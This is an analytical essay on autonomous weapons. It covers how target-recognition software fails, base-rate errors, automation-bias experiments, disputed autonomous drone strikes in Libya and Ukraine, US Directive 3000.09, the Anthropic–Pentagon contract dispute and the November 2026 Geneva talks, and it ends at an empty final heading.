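An armed robot that can drive itself still cannot fire without a link to its operator, unless the army lets software choose the targets. If the Droid had lost its link during an attack, it could have driven itself back to cover, but that would have left the crossroads undefended. Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy and probably to achieve it at scale. According to Noone, the remaining obstacle is rough ground, which would delay a self-driving robot but not a stationary gun that picks its own targets.

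## Machine target recognition and the decision to fire

A gun that picks its own targets has to complete six steps to shoot at an enemy. A person or a machine can carry out each step.

| Step | What a person does | What a machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices something on the screen | Marks a patch that is warm, moving or unlike its surroundings |
| Classify | Judges what it is from its shape, clothing and behaviour | Gives it a label, such as "person" or "tank", and a score |
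| Track | Keeps the camera on it | Matches it from one frame to the next and predicts where it will go |
| Aim | Puts the crosshair on it | Measures the range, allows for movement and turns the gun |
| Decide | Judges whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile | Checks the label and score against rules that people set earlier |
| Fire | Presses the trigger | Sends the firing signal |

If a machine does everything except decide, a human is still in the loop, but the human may decide before the machine does its part. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target after an operator had chosen it. In a 2025 attack described in a press account in the AI Incident Database, a Ukrainian drone called the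 Bumblebee lost contact with its two operators as it dived, but its software stayed fixed on a building and steered the drone into the wall. The software did not need to decide anything, but without contact the operators could not have called off the attack if a civilian had stepped out of the door.

### How software recognises a target

Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the hottest spot in view, so a burning flare could draw them away. Later systems compared the camera image with stored patterns, such as a tank's outline or heat pattern from various angles, and reported a match if they were similar enough. A tank that has just been driving has a hot engine and tracks, but one that has stood still all night may be almost as cold as the ground, so the stored heat pattern no longer fits.

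Most newer systems use neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled pictures. The network can recognise a tank from an angle that those pictures don't show. But it may rely on anything that separates the labelled pictures, including the background, as one wolf classifier relied on snow. Its score measures how well a picture fits one category compared with the others it has learned. The score is not the probability that the label is correct, and a network can give a high score to a kind of object that was not in its training pictures.

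Distance makes every method less reliable. Suppose a camera takes a picture 1,000 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view. At one kilometre, the picture covers about 175 metres, so each pixel covers 17.5 cm. A person half a metre wide is about three pixels across, and a rifle barrel is much thinner than one pixel. A tank 3.5 metres wide is 20 pixels across.

Smoke and dust hide parts of the target and weaken the contrast of the rest. Camouflage breaks up the outline or masks the heat. An inflatable decoy has the shape that the software was trained to detect, so the software can label it "tank" with a high score. A network trained on summer footage from a desert range may also do badly in a muddy wood in November. Testers will miss this if they test it on more footage from the same range. Training likewise improved TravSUITE less at a site that was not in its training data.

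### Twenty wrong flags out of 29

Even a classifier that performs as well in the field as in testing can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a robot's camera scans 1,000 people in a town, and ten of them are fighters. The software catches 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. On average it flags 9.5 fighters (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 other people (0.02 × 990), or about 29 people in all. About 20 of the 29 are not fighters. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

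9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 0.32.

The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the software as 98 percent accurate, because it labels about 980 of the 1,000 people correctly.

The software does badly here because fighters are rare. If 900 of the 1,000 people were fighters, as they might be in a trench, the same software would flag 855 fighters and two other people. A threshold like the one in Arkin's governor would therefore protect civilians only if its certainty figure were adjusted for the share of people nearby who were fighters, which changes from street to street.

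The army could make the software stricter. If it then wrongly flagged one non-fighter in 1,000 but caught only 60 percent of fighters, it would flag about six fighters and one other person, and miss four fighters. A second classifier would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the original error rates, both would flag about nine fighters and 0.4 other people. But two programs that examine the same blurred picture are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

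Tanks are much easier for software to recognise because few civilian objects resemble them. It is harder to tell whose tank it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and capture vehicles from each other. An apparent tank may also be a decoy or an abandoned wreck, though attacking one wastes a weapon and usually harms nobody.

### Conduct that a camera does not show

Civilians lose their legal protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a camera may not show whether they are doing so. A man digging beside a road at night could look the same on camera whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. A local soldier might know that the drain flooded yesterday. Software could monitor the man for longer and detect whether he puts anything in the hole, but it would still need a rule for what counts as taking a direct part.

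An Australian experiment illustrates how hard it is to define conduct in measurable terms. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes how military cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon station. The researchers told them that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and that they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers needed a correct answer for each film clip, so they scored a shot as correct if the person produced a rifle or handgun and as wrong if the person produced a camera or phone. Software trained on those answers would learn to recognise guns rather than hostile intent.

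### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The usual remedy for these errors is to have a person approve each attack. Air defence crews had long worked with software that picks out targets, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq their supervision failed to prevent fatal mistakes.

The US Army's Patriot system detects incoming missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. It also fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

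In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft when the coalition controlled the sky. Part of the answer, according to the board's summary, is that although Patriot crews had no orders to shoot down aircraft, the system's software had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile.

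The shootings are also a real example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly attacked aircraft on two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. But those two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the 11 targets that the summary describes Patriot attacking.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). US Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification transponder, a radio that answers a coded signal to show that the aircraft is friendly. According to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

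The board blamed the wider system. The identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

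It also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so the shootings do not prove that the operators trusted the computer too much. They may have had little other information. A person who must approve a target can correct the software only if they have time and another source of information, such as a second sensor or a radio call to the aircraft's base.

People can also introduce errors. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

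### Experiments on following a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed human analyst or AI, and could change their answer, which they did 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. This suggests that people moderately familiar with AI may trust it more than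 those who know very little or a lot about it.

Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, they estimated that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3 percent of the rounds with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group. Cadets switched answers almost twice as often when told that the AI adviser had been extensively tested.

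The difference might come from military training, but the study cannot confirm that because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

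Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably greatly overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if those rounds were included (five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine).

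Another experiment found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants chose whether to launch a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before any advice to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

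The software's labels, by contrast, had no significant effect on whether the Australian cadets made the right decision. Some clips had correct labels on the screen, some had wrong ones and some had none. After the first round, with 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the film was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for 27 new cadets. They again found no significant effect, though with so few people the second round could easily have missed a modest one.

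The results probably differ because of how much people could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a briefly shown symbol, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer. The Australians could watch the person and the weapon. If so, people defer to software most when they have poor visual information, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model real military procedure, and none of these experiments involved trained operators in combat.

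### Ten robots and one operator

The more robots one operator supervises, the less time the operator has to check each target. Suppose ten robots each scan 1,000 people an hour in the town from the earlier example. Together they flag about 293 people an hour, which leaves the operator about 12 seconds for each. If a careful check takes a minute, the operator can keep up with only two robots. With ten, most of the people flagged will wait for a decision, escape before it is made, or have it made in a hurry.

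A careful operator would prevent most wrong attacks. If an operator accepted false flags at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, he or she would approve attacks on fewer than two of the 20 people flagged by mistake in each 1,000. At the public's rate, the operator would approve attacks on between three and four, and at the rate in Holbrook's experiment, 11 or 12. These rates come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide. Even at the cadets' rate, if the operator also approved attacks on all 9.5 fighters, about 15 percent of the approved targets would not be fighters.

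Armies have begun to approve targets much faster and with far fewer people. Maven Smart System is American software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. These figures do not measure how often the targets were wrong.

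Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to suggest people to attack, claimed that officers had only seconds to approve each name. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think this was probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the most important human decision was how much confidence to require, which commanders decided before any particular name came up.

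### The SGR-A1 and the Kargu-2

The SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, often appears in lists of machines that already choose whom to kill. It detects people by heat and movement and alerts a command centre. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, then uses voice recognition to check for an access code. It therefore identifies enemies mainly by their location. That is reasonable where hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to be, but a North Korean soldier trying to defect would not know the code.

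According to published descriptions, the gun had a fully automatic firing mode. A company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied this in 2010, saying in response to a Popular Science article that the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected. Neither side cited a case in which the gun had fired by itself.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area and then dive onto a target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes fighting in 2020 in which forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli. According to a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The letter adds that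 the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, although many readers took it as a report of the first such killing. The word "or" leaves open which machines made the attacks, "remotely" suggests that a person may have been involved, and the drones' ability to attack without a link does not mean that they did so. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not state for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

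The drone's manufacturer, STM, denied that it could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent reported that STM had described it as using machine learning to select and engage targets. STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomous targeting and a diplomatic reason to deny it, so neither statement settles whether the drone had that ability. Although the panel's report is good evidence that the drone was in Libya, it is weak evidence about whether a person or the software chose its targets.

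### Claims from Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

The claims from Ukraine are more specific, but they concern aircraft. The units that operate Ukraine's armed ground robots say people still decide when to shoot.

The earliest claim dates from about mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukrainian forces reportedly sent drones in a "Terminator mode" to find and kill Russians near the town of Chasiv Yar without human oversight, but it treats the report as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a Ukrainian defence industry figure named Kokhanovskyy, who said "Everything it sees will be killed" and described a single test with ten drones and no video link.

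If his account is accurate, the drones met the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and their operators had given them no way to distinguish a surrendering soldier from any other. But SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that no footage shows the drones hitting anyone. The Ukrainians later flew ordinary drones over the area, found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the test drones had hit them. That is plausible, but artillery and piloted drones kill people on that front daily and may have hit them instead.

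In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike, according to Firstpost. A person may well have chosen the position. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, found that humans still made all attack decisions in Ukraine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The report also found that autonomous navigation had raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which is a reason armies want more automation.

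Russia has reportedly built drones that can attack without a communication link. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes one that finds its own targets and has hit groups of people, including at markets. OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026) describes a long-range drone with automatic target recognition that can complete an attack after losing contact with its operator. Both are machine-written summaries of press reports, so they show little beyond what people have claimed. Russia has an obvious motive for such designs, because jamming the link does not stop a drone that can attack without one.

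The strongest case so far is an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the area since May. They showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two drones from the attack, each containing an Nvidia computer. Ukraine had earlier found similar wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop.

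OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) goes too far in calling the attack a confirmed case of a drone selecting its own target. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna would mean that nobody could approve or stop the attack in its last moments, but the same is true of many cruise missiles, which fly to targets chosen by a person. A camera and computer could guide a drone to a petrol station that Russian planners had picked in advance, or they could search the city for anything resembling a stored category. To tell which happened, investigators would need the drone's software and the orders its crew gave it before launch.

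## Rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, although the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to them as to any other weapon. In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted its own policy, which binds only the department. Governments have discussed a treaty in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to work on a text for two more years but did not decide whether it would be binding.

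### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 to 24 pages and gained a flowchart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, also found that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the dangers.

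Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons bans autonomous weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes weapons that a person can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, identify and rank possible targets and choose when to fire.

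The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without marking each tank, and will still know roughly where the attack will fall. Selecting every tank of a certain model would be too broad, because the operator would not know how many tanks the weapon would find or what would be near them.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" and does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise all the judgment beforehand, by choosing the place, the time and the kinds of target. This flexibility is useful because a ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a drone crew watching a house may have hours. But it also makes violations hard to prove.

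The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Testers must try the weapon against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", similar to the tolerance level Simpson and Müller proposed, but it gives no figure. The department's research chief oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds.

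### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

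Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely operated or self-driving vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as a jammer does.

The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, but equipment can have people inside it. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though Patriots killed three friendly aircrew in 2003.

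The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as putting a weapon into use, so an armed prototype can take part in them without the second approval. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply if the Army revived the Intelligent Munitions System from Future Combat Systems and classed it as a minefield.

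### An armed ground vehicle in two modes

Suppose an armed UGV has two modes. In approval mode, the gun fires only at targets the operator has selected. In free mode, the software selects the targets. The table shows how the directive applies to different versions of this vehicle.

| What the vehicle can do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at a man the operator has marked on the screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
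| Fire at three trucks the operator has marked, in an order the software chooses | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fire at any enemy truck in a valley until dusk | Autonomous | Yes |
| Do the same while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| Shoot down drones attacking the vehicle while an operator watches | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| Switch between approval mode and free mode | Both | Yes |

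A vehicle with both modes needs the review even if commanders expect to use free mode rarely. A manufacturer could not avoid the review by selling the vehicle with only approval mode and adding free mode in a software update, because the directive also covers modifications to existing weapons. If officials approved a vehicle for use in the desert, using it in a town could require another review.

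The officials might, for example, approve free mode for attacking armoured vehicles in one valley for up to four hours. If a tank the UGV is tracking then drives out of the valley, the UGV must break off or ask the operator what to do. If jamming has cut the radio link, it must break off. In approval mode, a UGV that lost the link could not attack anything new, but it could finish attacking a target the operator had already selected, as the Ukrainian Bumblebee drone did when it lost contact during its dive.

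The classification depends partly on how the department intends to use a vehicle, so one whose software could fire without approval still counts as semi-autonomous if nobody intends to use it that way. The directive prohibits commanders from using or modifying weapons in ways that would need a review the weapons have not had. This protection depends on commanders obeying, since the directive does not require engineers to make unapproved use impossible.

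The exemption for weapons that defend robots was new in 2023. It would suit a war like the one in Ukraine, where small drones are the main threat to ground vehicles, and few people would object to a robot shooting down a drone. But the exemption, read literally, also covers a robot that fires on a crewed armoured car attacking it, because an armoured car is equipment too.

### What changed in 2026

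In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a shift from current practice, which the doctrine describes as having a human in the loop, to having a human on the loop. The doctrine says the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

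A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. But the assurance about a human in the loop covers only decisions the department considers critical.

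In June, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order emphasises the military chain of command but does not specify whether the update should loosen or tighten the rules. The deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

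On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has told its staff to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and "autonomous fires" so that units receive them by fiscal year 2028. The Army has missed several earlier dates for robotic combat vehicles. "Autonomous" in such plans may refer only to driving, so they do not establish that the Army wants vehicles to choose their own targets.

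### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI can try to set their own limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

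Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the company sued.

The limit Anthropic wanted was stricter than the department's own directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. NDTV reports that Anthropic wanted the limit because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the technology not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and because the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better technology could remove only the first objection.

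The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments and their courts, not suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons a country uses. An army also takes a risk by depending on a company that can object in the middle of a war. In February 2026, for example, Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals. In Anthropic's favor, a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and refusing to sell it for a dangerous use is a normal way to avoid negligence. If the Pentagon's AI does not select targets by itself, as the official told Bloomberg, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have had little effect on the department at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who would decide on later uses.

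The June memorandum took the Pentagon's side. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A company can still refuse to sell to the government, but it will find it harder to sell on terms stricter than the government's own.

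### The campaign and the Geneva talks

In November 2012, the month the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The following spring, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign now wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest.

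Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and states can add more. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2019 the parties reached their first joint result, endorsing eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. The principles are not binding and prohibit nothing, which helps explain why countries with opposite aims could accept them.

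In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons. It proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and length of use, and use where civilians are present. The proposal could allow a robot that attacked only tanks in an area without civilians, but it would ban one that attacked soldiers.

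The CCW's review conference that December was the first chance to turn these ideas into a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it agreed only that government experts would keep talking. Vårt Land's *Null framgang i arbeidet for å forby drapsroboter* (2021) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the countries whose opposition prevented a stronger outcome. HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”* names Russia, India and the United States among those that doubted a treaty was needed.

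Supporters also turned to the United Nations General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote but are not binding. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to an ICRC statement reported by Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the resolution called for negotiations on an instrument.

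### The review conference of November 2026

In September 2026, the expert group agreed by consensus on "elements for an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument should be a binding treaty or something weaker, such as a political declaration. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups argued that states could base a protocol on the elements, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. They wanted states to allow one year to negotiate it.

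Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th. Delegates argued until just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The conference asked the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, instead of granting the mandate the seven countries wanted. Anews reports that the experts will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which could still be a binding protocol. Because the experts, like the conference, decide by consensus, a state that opposes binding rules can also block a recommendation for them.

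Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so participants settled on a weaker one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The article translates the chosen verb as "develop", while English-language reports use "elaborate". "Negotiate" suggests that governments have accepted the goal of an agreement between them, whereas experts can elaborate a text that governments never adopt.

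Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

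Both descriptions have some basis. The experts now have to produce a text, whereas the 2021 conference gave them no concrete goal. But the new mandate does not require any state to accept limits on its weapons, and it lasts twice as long as the seven countries wanted.

Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. The Guardian stressed Russian objections. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* cites Reuters as reporting that Russia raised procedural objections and that the United States and Israel also opposed the proposed approach. In the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the obstruction, but mostly Russia. These accounts are consistent if several countries opposed a treaty and Russia did most of the obstructing. The other opponents may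 have been content to let it, and nobody can tell whether they would have accepted the stronger mandate if Russia had given way.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference was probably Julien Thoni, the name given in Yeni Şafak and a later Anews article. An earlier Anews article calls him Julien Thorneycroft.

### What the main parties want, and why

The United States opposes a mandate for binding rules and has emphasised the possible benefits of autonomous weapons, including precision. If a weapon can hit a tank without destroying the house next to it, banning that weapon could lead to more civilian deaths. However, a treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would not affect precise weapons that a person aims, and precision does not help if the software has chosen the wrong target.

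Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough, and it doubts the need for a new treaty. Its strongest military reason for this position is probably that autonomous drones can attack despite jamming. Ukraine has the same interest, so this alone cannot explain Russia's position.

**Israel** also opposed the seven countries' approach. Air defence is the best reason for a country in its position to do so, because rockets and drones can arrive in numbers too large for people to approve each interception. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue more generally that machines can respond faster than human operators. Yet the ICRC's proposal would restrict such defences without banning them, as long as their effects were predictable and they did not target people.

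China appears to have become more open to a treaty. In 2023, *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, listed China among the countries that had consistently resisted one. Bot Mutiny's account of the 2026 conference groups China and Iran with Ukraine and European members of NATO, and apparently not with the opponents. A treaty could restrain American weapons as well as Chinese ones, and it would restrict China little if it used the narrow definition of autonomous weapons that China has proposed.

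Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cited the Guardian. Ukraine has reportedly tested drones with no human oversight, but it has reasons to accept limits. Russian drones regularly kill Ukrainian civilians, and because people still approve its ground robots' shots, Ukraine would give up less than a country that doesn't require such approval. The danger for Ukraine is that it would obey a treaty while Russia ignored it.

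The campaign counts just over 95 states that want binding rules soon. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, gives about 100, and the highest estimate is more than 100. Their best argument is that states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies have bought it in large numbers and come to rely on it. Most of these countries also have little chance of winning an arms race in autonomous weapons, so a ban would protect them more than it would constrain them. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could eventually obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

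The ICRC bases its position on unpredictability. Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, who knows roughly where the bullet will go, a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, and so cannot properly judge whether the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. This argument is strong against long, wide-ranging missions but much weaker against a missile defence system that operates for a few minutes over an empty stretch of sea, which is why the ICRC would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

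### Which weapons would the rules cover?

A broad definition of autonomous weapons would include systems that armed forces have used for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and governments that own these systems would refuse to sign a treaty banning them. China used a narrow definition in 2018, when it proposed banning only weapons that, among other features, could not be switched off once activated and could learn and expand their abilities by themselves. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so this ban would apply to almost nothing.

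The two-part approach makes the definition less important, because states could define autonomous weapons broadly, ban the most dangerous and set conditions for the others. They would still have to agree on which weapons to ban, and Thoni said the next two years of talks would deal with this.

Human approval also complicates any definition. A robot that waits for an operator's approval is not autonomous, but an operator who has 12 seconds per target may approve almost everything the software suggests. A treaty that covered only weapons without an approval step would not restrict that practice. Requiring a minimum quality of human control would address this, but states would first have to agree on how to measure it.

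### Is existing law enough?

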